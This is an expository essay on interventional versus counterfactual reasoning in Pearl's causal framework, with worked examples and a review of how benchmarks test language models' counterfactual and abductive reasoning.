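# Counterfactual and interventional reasoning in language models: what abduction adds and how to test for it

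## Three kinds of causal question

Statisticians and computer scientists who study causal reasoning distinguish interventional questions from counterfactual ones. An interventional question asks what happens if we set a variable to a certain value, such as whether a patient's headache will go away if she takes an aspirin. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened, had something been different, in a case whose outcome is already known. For example, if she took the aspirin and her headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin?

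Researchers now put both kinds of question to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but disagree about what the answers show. Their disagreement is hard to follow without the underlying theory.

Interventional and counterfactual questions about the same event can have very different answers. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Heads and tails were equally likely to win, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But because you lost, the coin must have landed tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Both calculations use the same coin and rules, but the counterfactual one also uses the result of this flip.

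### Structural causal models

Pearl's theory of causation rests on the structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes and of hidden variables. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model as having four parts: a set V of variables that the model explains, a set U of background variables whose values come from outside it, a function for each variable in V that computes its value from some of the other variables and some of the background ones, and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. The U variables are the hidden variables, also called "latent", "exogenous" or "noise" variables. If no variable causes itself through a loop, one setting u of all the hidden variables determines the value of every other variable in the model. In many applications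 u stands for an individual, such as one patient together with everything about that patient that the equations leave out.

Their smallest example is a dice game in which someone rolls two fair dice, U₁ and U₂, out of sight and announces only their sum, X = U₁ + U₂, and difference, Y = U₁ − U₂. The model consists of these two equations and the probabilities of the dice rolls. If the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference must be 0 and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1.

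An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The intervention is written do(X = x), or do(x) for short. In the dice game, do(X = 2) describes an announcer who reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. Unlike an honest report of 2, this forced report is no evidence about the dice. It also has no effect on them, so the difference is 0 as often as before, and P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

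### The ladder of causation

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, usually called the "ladder of causation".

Level 1, association, concerns which things occur together. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of how often a person with a headache takes an aspirin. Counting cases is enough to answer this kind of question, which is written as the conditional probability P(y | x), the chance of outcome y among the cases in which X happens to be x.

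Level 2, intervention, concerns the results of acting, as in "If I take an aspirin now, will my headache go?" It is written P(Y | do(x)), the distribution of Y once somebody sets X to x. A randomised trial can estimate this distribution because chance, rather than anything about the patients, decides who gets the drug. Passive records are generally not enough. Pearl points out that a shop cannot learn what doubling a price would do from sales data alone, because customers may react to this increase differently from how they reacted when the price last rose.

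Level 3, the counterfactual level, covers questions about past cases, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" The notation is P(Y_x | e), the distribution Y would have had if X had been x, given the evidence e of what happened. Pearl's example is the probability that Joe, who had two years of college, would earn some other salary had he finished, given what he actually earns. Courts ask such questions when they want to know whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act.

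The expression about Joe mixes two worlds, one in which he has a degree (before the bar) and one in which he does not (after the bar). Level 2 notation cannot express this. It allows a condition, as in P(y | do(x), z), but z is observed in the world that results from the intervention. A Level 3 condition can contradict the hypothetical change.

A model good enough to answer Level 3 questions is also good enough to answer questions at the lower levels, but the reverse does not hold. Experiments cannot settle retrospective questions because nobody can take patients who received a drug and run them again without it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that information from one level almost always leaves questions at higher levels open.

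### Abduction, action and prediction

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes a three-step procedure for answering any Level 3 question when the full structural causal model is known.

1. Abduction: use the evidence e to update the probabilities of the hidden variables, from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with the constant x.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the updated hidden variables and compute Y.

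In the model Y = 2X + U, let Y be how many centimetres a plant grows in a month and X the number of doses of fertiliser it gets. U is the effect of everything else about the plant (soil, light, seed), measured in centimetres above or below the norm, so it averages 0 across plants. Suppose the gardener hands out doses without regard to these other factors, so X and U are unrelated.

One plant got a single dose and grew 5 centimetres. How much would it have grown with two doses? The abduction step solves 5 = 2 × 1 + U, which gives U = 3, meaning the plant is in a good spot. The action step sets X to 2. The prediction step computes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 centimetres.

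Now suppose we give two doses to a new plant about which we know nothing. Predicting its growth is the interventional question, P(Y | do(X = 2)). We have no evidence about this plant's U, so we use the whole distribution of U, which has mean 0. The plant will therefore grow 4 centimetres on average.

Both calculations use the same equation and make the same change to X. Their answers, 7 and 4, differ by the value of U, which enters the first calculation only because somebody measured the first plant. If that plant had grown 2 centimetres, U would have been 0 and both answers would have been 4. Both would also have been 4 if the gardener had recorded the single dose but not the growth, because the dose alone gives no information about U.

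Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* gives a quicker way to get 7, using a general formula for linear models, where each unit of X adds β to Y. If a case had X = x₀ and Y = y₀, then with X = x₁ it would have had Y = y₀ + β(x₁ − x₀), which here is 5 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 7. This calculation still includes the inference about U, because the observed 5 already contains the 3, but in a linear model that inference takes almost no work and U never has to be written down. There is no such general formula for nonlinear models, where the answer can also depend on the distribution of the hidden variables.

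The action step involves supposing that something had been different, which is not the same as learning that it was. Pearl shows this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. In the first sentence, we treat the premise as new information and combine it with the known fact that Kennedy died, so there must have been another killer. In the second, we imagine going back, stopping Oswald from shooting and letting events run on, which leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

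### When the evidence leaves room for doubt

One measurement determined the plant's hidden variable exactly. More often, the evidence only narrows the possibilities, so the answer is a probability. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the example of a driver who chooses between two routes to work by tossing a coin. Half of all days are bad days, when both routes jam. Independently, each route has a 1/2 chance of an accident, which jams only that route. This morning the driver took route 1 and hit a jam. The counterfactual question is whether route 0 would have been clear.

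A clear road needs a good day and no accident on route 0, so the interventional answer for do(route 0) on an arbitrary morning is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The counterfactual question is about this morning, when route 1 was jammed. The jam rules out the combination of a good day and no accident on route 1, which leaves three equally likely combinations, only one of which has a good day. The chance of a good day therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The chance of an accident on route 0 stays at 1/2, because the jam on route 1 gives no evidence about it. The counterfactual answer is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

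The difference can be much larger. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, considers a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match, with separate fair coins deciding whether each is present. Intervening to light a match produces a fire half the time. If we know there was no fire, the probability that lighting a match would have started one is only 1/3, because oxygen is present in one of the three equally likely combinations of the coins that are consistent with no fire. If a single coin decides both, the absence of fire means that there was no oxygen, and the probability is 0. Pearl is criticizing an inference he finds in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. When an action that tends to lose the reward fails, people infer that an action that tends to earn it would have succeeded. That inference works when the action alone determines the reward, but not when the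 success rate is an average over unmeasured factors.

A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues gives a different number at each level. A quarter of patients have a hidden natural resistance to a disease. A symptom appears in 95% of the resistant patients and in none of the others. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

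At Level 1 the drug looks beneficial, since 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. At Level 2 it is harmful, since 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% would survive if nobody did. The Level 3 question is how many of the patients who went untreated and died would have been saved by the drug. The answer is about 2%, because only resistant patients survive the drug. About 5% of untreated patients are resistant, compared with 25% of all patients, because doctors mostly treat the resistant ones. The share is even lower among untreated patients who died. A relative who read the Level 1 figures would blame the doctor for withholding the drug. Someone who knew only the Level 2 figure of 25% would still overstate the chance that the drug would have saved these patients more than tenfold.

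*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) explains how the recipe also distinguishes the levels. If the action step is empty, only updating on evidence and predicting remain, and the question is associational. If there is no evidence to update on, the abduction step is empty and the question is interventional. Only counterfactual questions can require both steps.

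"Abduction" has an older and wider meaning in philosophy. According to *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), Charles Sanders Peirce used the word to mean conjecturing something that would make a surprising fact unsurprising, and most later writers equate it with inference to the best explanation. Pearl's abduction requires no new hypothesis, since the model already lists the hidden variables and the step only revises their probabilities.

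### Why this matters for testing language models

A test question can be worded as a counterfactual and still supply every number the calculation needs, in which case it doesn't test abduction. Suppose the question about the plant also stated that U is 3. The answer would still be 7, but a model could find it by substituting into the equation, without using the 5 centimetres of observed growth. The question would then be interventional, and a model that can answer only interventional questions could pass a test labelled "counterfactual". *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier tests of language models have this defect. To separate the two abilities, the paper presents each problem in two versions, one that states the hidden value and one that leaves it out.

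## The case that a counterfactual question needs abduction

Vashishtha and colleagues criticize earlier tests, taking the strict view that a question is counterfactual only if answering it requires abduction. Otherwise, they say, it "collapses" to an interventional question. The best support for this view is an example in which two systems give the same results for every observation and experiment but different answers about a single patient.

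### Two models that no experiment can separate

Suppose a doctor tosses a fair coin, X, to decide whether a patient gets a drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0). A second fair coin, U, stands for everything else about the patient, and nobody sees how it lands. Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

In model A, Y = U, so the drug does nothing. In model B, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match. The drug therefore cures every patient with U = 0 and prevents recovery in every patient with U = 1. Each row of this table has probability 1/4.

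| X (drug) | U (hidden) | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An observer sees only each patient's X and Y. Both models produce each of the four combinations of X and Y a quarter of the time, so observational records can't distinguish the models, however many patients they cover.

Experiments can't distinguish the models either. If we withhold the drug from everyone, Y equals U in both models and half the patients recover. If we give it to everyone, Y equals U in model A and the opposite of U in model B, and half still recover in each. The only other variable we can set is Y, and setting it has no effect on X in either model.

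One patient got the drug and recovered, so X = 1 and Y = 1. Would this patient have recovered without it? In model A, Y = 1 means that U = 1, so with X = 0 the patient still recovers. In model B, 1 xor U = 1 means that U = 0, so with X = 0 we get Y = 0 xor 0 = 0, and the patient does not recover.

Anyone who skips abduction and relies on the experiments will say that the chance of recovery without the drug was 1/2, which is wrong in both models. Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of the example, adapted from one of Pearl's, in which the patient took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in one of their models but would have lived in the other, so the treatment is to blame for the death only in the second.

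### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the gap between experiments and counterfactuals is normal, even though the exact cancellation of cures and harms in model B may look contrived. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers models that have no causal loops and whose observed variables take finitely many values. Level 3 collapses to Level 2 for a system if every model that matches it on all interventional probabilities also matches it on all counterfactual ones. Experiments would then settle every counterfactual question about that system.

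According to the theorem, if you drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that its levels collapse would be 0.

Some counterfactual questions don't need abduction. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on. Flipping the switch always changes the lamp, so no hidden variable can be making a difference, and we know what the lamp would have done on any past occasion if the switch had been in the other position.

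To prove the theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues show how to alter a typical model so that only its counterfactual probabilities change. They illustrate this with their example of the drug and the hidden resistance. Most doctors in it prescribe the drug when they see the symptom, so some resistant patients would survive only if they had the symptom. Others, whose doctors do the reverse, would survive only if they did not have it. Bareinboim and colleagues remove 0.5% of the population from each of these groups and add 0.5% who would survive with or without the symptom and 0.5% who would die either way.

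The numbers of deaths and survivals stay the same whatever anyone observes or sets, so no experiment can detect the change. But the share of patients who would survive either way has risen by half a percentage point. Turning model B into model A makes the same kind of change across the whole population.

The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from data without knowing the model's equations. Bareinboim and colleagues note that every quantity at every level can be computed from a fully specified model, and that sciences such as molecular biology and Newtonian physics can sometimes supply one. They also warn against reading the theorem as a general ban on causal inference, since much of the field consists of finding modest assumptions that make it possible to answer a higher-level question from lower-level data.

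Tests of language models often print the equations or the program in the question. A model that has read "Y = X xor U" has all the causal knowledge it needs, so the theorem doesn't account for a wrong answer. The model failed to work out the answer from the information it had. The theorem does explain why the equations have to be there, because a question about our patient that supplied only the results of experiments would have no single right answer.

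### When the question collapses

Equations alone do not decide whether a question needs abduction. It also depends on the evidence. Pearl's three steps amount to one sum:

P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u 1[Y_x(u) = y] · P(u | e)

Y_x(u) is the value of Y when we set X to x and the hidden variables have the values u. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. So we add up the probabilities, given the evidence e, of all the values of the hidden variables that would produce y.

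If the question states that the hidden variables have the values u₀, then P(u | e) is 1 for u₀ and 0 for everything else, and the answer is Y_x(u₀). The rest of the evidence adds no information, because the equations and u₀ already imply it. The plant question with U = 3 written into it is an example. The question only has to state the hidden variables that still affect Y once X is fixed. In models A and B, the only such variable is U, so the result of the doctor's coin flip doesn't affect the answer.

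Vashishtha and colleagues use the example of a short program that takes an input x and a hidden number r, which decides what branch the program follows. When it ran with x = 1, its output showed that r was at least 0.3. We need that inference to find out what the program would have returned with x = 3. But if the question is what it would have returned had we set r to 0.4 and x to 3, we can run the program on those two numbers and ignore the earlier output.

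A question can also collapse while the hidden variables stay hidden. Let the evidence be Z = z, where Z is something that X does not affect. Z would then have had the same value if X had been x, so Z_x(u) = Z(u) for every u, and

P(Y_x = y | Z = z) = P(Y_x = y, Z_x = z) / P(Z_x = z) = P(Y = y | do(x), Z = z).

The first step replaces Z with Z_x, and the second is the definition of a conditional probability under an intervention. The result belongs to Level 2, and a trial can estimate it. In the resistance example, the symptom comes before the treatment, so the treatment can't change it. Suppose we ask whether a patient without the symptom would have survived on the drug, and we know nothing else about the patient. We can give the drug to a random sample of patients without the symptom and count the survivors, who will make up about 1.6% of the sample.

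This no longer works if the evidence includes an effect of X. For the plant that grew 5 centimetres, P(Y | do(X = 2), Y = 5) describes plants that got two doses and grew 5 centimetres, so it gives a growth of 5 rather than the counterfactual 7.

The actual value of X is also evidence about U. In the resistance example, learning that a patient went untreated lowers the chance of survival on the drug from 25% to about 5%, even before we know whether the patient lived. When a coin decides who gets the drug, as in models A and B, X alone gives no information about U, and the chance of recovery stays at 1/2.

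A counterfactual (Level 3) question requires the answerer to learn about a hidden variable from a world where X had one value, then use what they learned in a world where X has another. Inferring something hidden does not by itself make a question counterfactual. When a doctor sees the symptom, the probability of resistance, a hidden variable, rises from 25% to 100%, but a researcher can build the same inference into an experiment by enrolling only patients with the symptom. Plecko and Bareinboim accordingly list the full three-step procedure as able to answer questions at all three levels.

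### Does the question change, or only the work?

One objection is that Pearl himself calls Y_x(u) a counterfactual, even though u is specified. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, uses Ohm's law, V = IR, as an example. If the current in a resistor had been twice as large, the voltage would have been too, though nobody can run both currents through the resistor at once. Pearl adds that we read every mathematical function hypothetically in this way. If that is right, a sentence about the resistor is still a counterfactual when someone tells us R. We just don't have to calculate R by dividing the measured voltage by the measured current.

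Or suppose two gardeners look at the plant that grew 5 centimetres. One has tested the soil and light and knows that U is 3, and the other has not. You ask both how much the plant would have grown with two doses. The one who knows U has less to work out, but it would be odd to say that you had asked them different kinds of question, since you asked both about the same plant, the same month and the same dose that it never got.

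Vashishtha and colleagues themselves leave room for this objection in an appendix, where they distinguish interventions, which concern changes in the future, from counterfactuals, which concern changes to the past. By that criterion, a question about a program that has already run is still counterfactual even when the hidden number is printed next to the question.

The levels of the causal hierarchy are best read as classifying a question together with the evidence given with it. In P(Y_x | e), the evidence e is part of the query, so changing e changes the query. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) describes a hierarchy of queries in which each level requires more detailed information than the one below. The name "counterfactual" does not by itself put Y_x(u) at the top level. Bareinboim and colleagues introduce Y_x(u) in their account of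 Level 2, because averaging it over all individuals gives the ordinary interventional probabilities.

The coins show that this is more than a convention about labels. Models A and B gave the same experimental results only because nobody could see U. If U is visible, an experimenter can give the drug to patients with U = 0. None of them recover in model A, and all of them recover in model B. So once the question states U, experiments of this kind are enough to answer it. The same is true for the gardener who knows U, since the answer for this plant is also the answer for any new plant with U = 3.

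The reply shows that a correct answer to a question with the hidden variable U stated is no evidence that the answerer can infer U. This is enough to justify Vashishtha and colleagues' approach of testing each problem with U both stated and withheld. The reply does not show that a question with U stated is no longer counterfactual in the ordinary sense. People who define a counterfactual by its false premise will still call it one, and Pearl's use of the word partly supports them.

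### Dawid's objection

The coin example can also be used to argue against the structural view. The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that we should do without counterfactuals. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) points out that we can never observe what would have happened under the other treatment, and that we can't check our assumptions about it even though our conclusions may depend on them. He appeals to a principle he calls Jeffreys's Law, which says that models no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. Models A and B violate it. Bareinboim and colleagues take the example to show that counterfactual questions need more information than experiments provide, but Dawid's principle implies that we shouldn't draw either conclusion about the patient.

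Dawid accepts interventional questions, such as "Will it help if I take aspirin?", but sees a problem with counterfactual questions about the past, such as "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" For interventions, he has proposed a framework based on statistical decision theory, which Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, finds compatible in many respects with the causal graphs Pearl uses. The dispute over counterfactuals continues. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and a co-author respond to proposals by Pearl and others for choosing treatments for individual patients, and call the approach "dangerously misguided".

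Pearl answered in 2000 that some of these assumptions can be tested by comparing experiments with ordinary records. One of the two he names is exogeneity, which means that the people who take a treatment do not differ from the others in how they would respond to it. If it holds, ordinary records and experiments should show the same survival rates. In the resistance example, the two rates for the drug are 74% and 25%, so exogeneity is false.

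Monotonicity means that the treatment never harms anyone who would have done well without it. If it holds, giving the drug to everyone cannot lower the survival rate. In the same example, 44% of all patients survive in ordinary practice, but only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, so monotonicity is false as well.

When both assumptions hold, a trial is enough to answer the question about the past. Suppose headaches go away for 60% of people who take aspirin and 45% of people who don't. By monotonicity, anyone who would recover without aspirin would also recover with it, so 45% of people recover either way and 15% recover only if they take it. Of the people who took aspirin and recovered, 15 in 60, or 25%, recovered because of it.

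Data can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. Every recovery rate is 1/2 in both models A and B, so the data are consistent with monotonicity even if model B is true and the drug harms half the patients. An investigator who assumes monotonicity will pick model A solely because of that assumption.

Pearl's other suggestion is to test the same people repeatedly. He interprets the question about the past headache as a prediction of how likely aspirin is to work for you next time if it worked last time. We can check this by following people through many headaches, provided that their relevant characteristics stay the same, which Pearl thinks is also testable in principle.

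Repeated trials would distinguish the two coin models if each patient kept the same U. If a patient who recovered on the drug went without it in the next episode, the patient would recover again in model A but not in model B. But if U is a fresh toss in every episode, the two models give the same results however many trials we run. Sometimes a second trial is impossible, for example because the patient has died. Even when the trial works, a follower of Dawid could say that it tested an ordinary prediction about the next headache, not a claim about the last one. Pearl would not see this as a problem, since he regards counterfactual claims as shorthand for scientific predictions.

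He also argues that Dawid's warning is either empty or self-contradictory. Untestable assumptions do no harm if the conclusions that depend on them have no practical consequences, and if the conclusions do have consequences, we can judge the assumptions by how those turn out. He compares Dawid's remedy to banning division to avoid dividing by zero.

The argument is too hasty. A court that awards damages because a drug killed someone is acting on the counterfactual that the patient would have lived without it. The award has large consequences for both parties, but later events may never show whether that counterfactual is true. Pearl's stronger argument is that banning counterfactuals would leave us unable even to ask the question the court has to answer.

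How much Dawid's objection matters depends on where the equations come from. For a real patient, the equations are a hypothesis, and no data may support the part that determines the counterfactual answer. In a puzzle or a computer program, somebody wrote the equations. Vashishtha and colleagues can find the counterfactual answer by rerunning their program with the same hidden number and a different input. The objection doesn't apply to tests of this kind, but it does apply to treating a high score on them as a sign that a language model can be trusted about real patients, for whom nobody has the equations.

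## The case that any premise contrary to fact makes a question counterfactual

The best-known philosophical accounts of counterfactuals contain no step like abduction. In "A Theory of Conditionals" (1968), Robert Stalnaker considers sentences of the form "If A had been true, C would have been true". On his account, such a sentence is true if C holds in the possible world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from ours.

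David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) opens with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. We judge this claim by imagining tailless kangaroos with an otherwise normal build, under normal gravity. We ignore possible worlds in which they get around on crutches, because those are too unlike ours.

Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about what happens when worlds tie for nearest. Suppose the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are French seems no nearer to ours than one where both are Italian, so it is hard to pick a single nearest world. Lewis's definition doesn't need one. For any premise A that could be true, "if A had held, C would have held" is true if some world where A and C both hold is nearer than every world where A holds and C does not. So it is false that Bizet would have been Italian if the two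 had been compatriots, and also false that Verdi would have been French.

Neither account mentions evidence or hidden variables. In the nearest world where the gardener's plant got two doses, the plant has the same soil and light, so it would have grown 7 centimetres. The gardener may need abduction to find this out, but abduction is not part of the sentence's meaning. On this view, a question is counterfactual because of its premise, whatever the answerer knows.

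The account's weak point is the word "nearest", which Stalnaker and Lewis leave to our judgement of similarity. A structural causal model replaces that judgement with a fixed rule about what to change. The two approaches agree about the plant example, and they differ mainly over what to call counterfactual, rather than over which sentences are true.

### How tests of language models took up the word

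Early tests of language models used "counterfactual" in this wider sense. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes CRASS (Frohberg and Binder, 2022) as a set of counterfactual conditionals rewritten as questions, with human-validated answers. Such a question might be, "A man dropped a glass on a stone floor. What would have happened if he had caught it?" IfQA (Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts a false "if" clause into a general-knowledge question and compares the model's answer with a reference answer.

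Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took the idea further by changing the rules of whole tasks. They treat a task as a function that turns an input into an output under certain conditions, which they call a world. The default world has the conditions that most text assumes, such as arithmetic in base 10, and any variation on these is a "counterfactual" world. The variation doesn't have to be strange, and they point out that base-9 addition is nothing new. In footnotes, they compare their setup to the possible worlds that linguists use to analyse meaning, and say informally that it can also be seen as a do-operation.

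One of their tasks is two-digit addition. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. So 7 + 2 is 10, and we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also 10, so the answer is 100. The procedure is the one taught at school, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

Wu and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the procedure for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while one that has mostly memorised base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 1,000 sums in each base and asked it to think step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, they asked it for the number that comes after a given one in base 9, and it got 90% of these right.

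GPT-4 had similar trouble with other changed rules. It correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the language counted positions in a list from 1 instead of 0.

These tests measure whether a model can set aside what it has learned and follow a changed premise. GPT-4 could do so to some extent, since it got far more base-9 sums right than it would have by guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. GPT-4's higher accuracy in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in computing than bases 9 and 11, suggests that it relied partly on familiarity.

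Wu and colleagues admit that a changed task may simply be harder. Base-9 sums, for example, have slightly more digits on average. Ordinary arithmetic errors are another possible cause. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate at adding whole numbers as the numbers got longer, mostly because they misaligned digits or failed to carry. But GPT-4 rarely made such errors on two-digit sums in base 10, so they can't account for most of its drop in base 9. Lack of practice accounts for much of the drop, since GPT-4's base-9 accuracy rose to 88.4% with 16 worked examples in the prompt.

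### What has happened since

Those scores are from 2023, and a change of base is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), four OpenAI models attempted a set of puzzles in base 10 and in other bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both released in 2024, solved every puzzle in both conditions. The puzzles differed from Wu and colleagues' sums, but those in other bases also required the models to stop assuming base 10.

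Models had more trouble with premises that contradict facts about the world. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the learned fact that Paris is in France but keep the learned fact that the tower is in Paris.

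Their main experiment used yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%. Each prompt gave the model a causal statement to assume and then asked whether one event would cause another. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% when the statement agreed with the model's existing knowledge, and between 60% and 75% when it added something new. For example, one prompt stated that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables and asked whether heavy rain improves his health. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the statement contradicted common knowledge.

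The questions themselves may explain part of that last result. In one example, the model had to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and say whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. Yamin and colleagues reason that rain would expand deserts and so promote cacti. But someone could reasonably answer no, because in the nearest world where rain spreads deserts, too much water still rots a cactus. The prompt leaves unclear how much ordinary biology to keep. Models may have ignored the premise in some of these cases and drawn different consequences from it in others.

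Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on invented facts, using questions with definite answers. The models first learned to combine two facts, as the question about the Eiffel Tower requires. After further training on questions with a false premise, they quickly learned the shortcut of repeating whatever name appeared in the premise. They never learned to ignore irrelevant premises, such as New York being in Canada when the question is about the Eiffel Tower. When Yamin and colleagues instead mixed false-premise questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. So models can learn when to use a false premise and when to ignore it, at least if they are small and the facts are simple.

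These comparisons are only fair if the true and false versions are equally hard. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier work for comparing a fictional dataset with an unrelated factual one, since a lower score on the fiction may mean that its questions are harder. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) avoids this problem by having models answer the same questions from a database and from a copy with altered contents. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with both when it only had to look up a value. On the hardest questions, which take several steps, it got 77.03% right with the original data and 58.11% with the altered data. Because the wording and steps are identical, this is better evidence that learned facts interfere with reasoning than the base-9 scores are. It also suggests that a model can use a single changed fact correctly but fail to keep using it over a longer chain of steps.

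Wang and colleagues study questions that have no single right answer, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" They put 220 of these to six models, and GPT-5.4 broke each response down into claims and the causal links between them. Half of the score is the share of those links that the response supports, and the other half is a grade for covering the points a good answer should mention. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 lowest, with 51.99. The automatic scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human judges.

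The faults behind these scores matter more than the totals, which are not pass rates. Among GPT-5.5's responses that scored below 60, 14.5% drifted from the premise and 49.3% had gaps in the causal story. For the other five models, 30% to 39% of such responses drifted, but gaps were the most common fault for all six. The wider usage was meant to test whether models keep to a false premise, but for GPT-5.5, the best model, this was a smaller problem than causal gaps.

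Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, explicitly link the wider usage to Pearl's ladder. They wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages, one per level. Level 2 questions concern the result of a new action, given the facts in the passage, and Level 3 questions concern conditions that conflict with those facts. After seeing a few examples, Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at Level 3, scored 93.28% at Level 1, 84.69% at Level 2 and 77.49% at Level 3. People scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%.

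Li and colleagues discarded any pair of events that leading models could link without reading the passage, so the facts a model has to set aside at Level 3 come from the passage. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, they come from training. A model could be good at setting aside one kind of fact and bad at setting aside the other.

### The charge that these questions are only interventions

Vashishtha and colleagues apply their criticism directly to the base-9 sum, arguing that changing the base is only the intervention do(base = 9) and that there is no hidden state to infer.

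The objection holds for this sum. The written answer depends on the two numerals and the base, and the question states all three. Knowing that 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 doesn't help work out the answer in base 9.

One could take the objection further, because the sum doesn't need the idea of an intervention either. The answer is 100 whether we set the base to 9 or learn that somebody is using base 9. All three levels of the ladder give the same answer, and the question is arithmetic under a stated rule.

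The nearest-world account does reveal an ambiguity, hidden by the do-notation, about what to keep fixed when the premise changes. Suppose we ask what 27 + 62 would have been if people had always counted in base 9. If we keep the numerals, 27 means twenty-five and 62 means fifty-six, and their total, eighty-one, is written 100. If we keep the quantities, we add twenty-seven and sixty-two, and their total, eighty-nine, is written 108. A test has to specify which to keep, and Wu and colleagues' tests keep the numerals.

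A small change makes the sum require abduction. Suppose someone adds 27 and 62 in an unknown base and writes 100. What would they have written if the numbers had been 48 and 35? Since 7 + 2 left a 0 in the last column, the base must be 9, so the answer is 84 rather than 83. The first sum is essential because it is the only evidence of the base. Wu and colleagues never hide the base, so their scores can't show whether GPT-4 could have worked it out.

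The same objection applies to other tests. The question about the Eiffel Tower doesn't mention that the tower is in Paris, but a model recalls this from training rather than inferring it from the outcome of a particular case. In one of Li and colleagues' Level 3 questions, a patient's blocked artery went untreated for four hours, and the passage says that the damage to the heart grew over that time. The question asks whether there would have been less damage if doctors had found the blockage at the initial screening. The passage gives both the delay and its effect, so the reader only has to imagine a shorter delay.

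The objection is weaker against Wang and colleagues' questions. Saying how the mobile internet would have developed without smartphones requires knowing how much people wanted mobile internet, and one way to judge that is by abduction from how quickly they bought smartphones. But Wang and colleagues grade the whole explanation, so their scores don't separate this inference from the rest of a good answer.

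### What the authors meant

Wu and colleagues wanted to know how far a model's skill extends beyond familiar conditions. They had no reason to hide the base, and doing so would have mixed two difficulties together. Vashishtha and colleagues concede in a footnote that many of the works they criticize concern robustness, generalization or the removal of bias, and were not meant to study counterfactuals in the causal sense. Their list includes one of Vashishtha's earlier papers, on gender bias. They still object that using the word "counterfactual" loosely can mislead readers.

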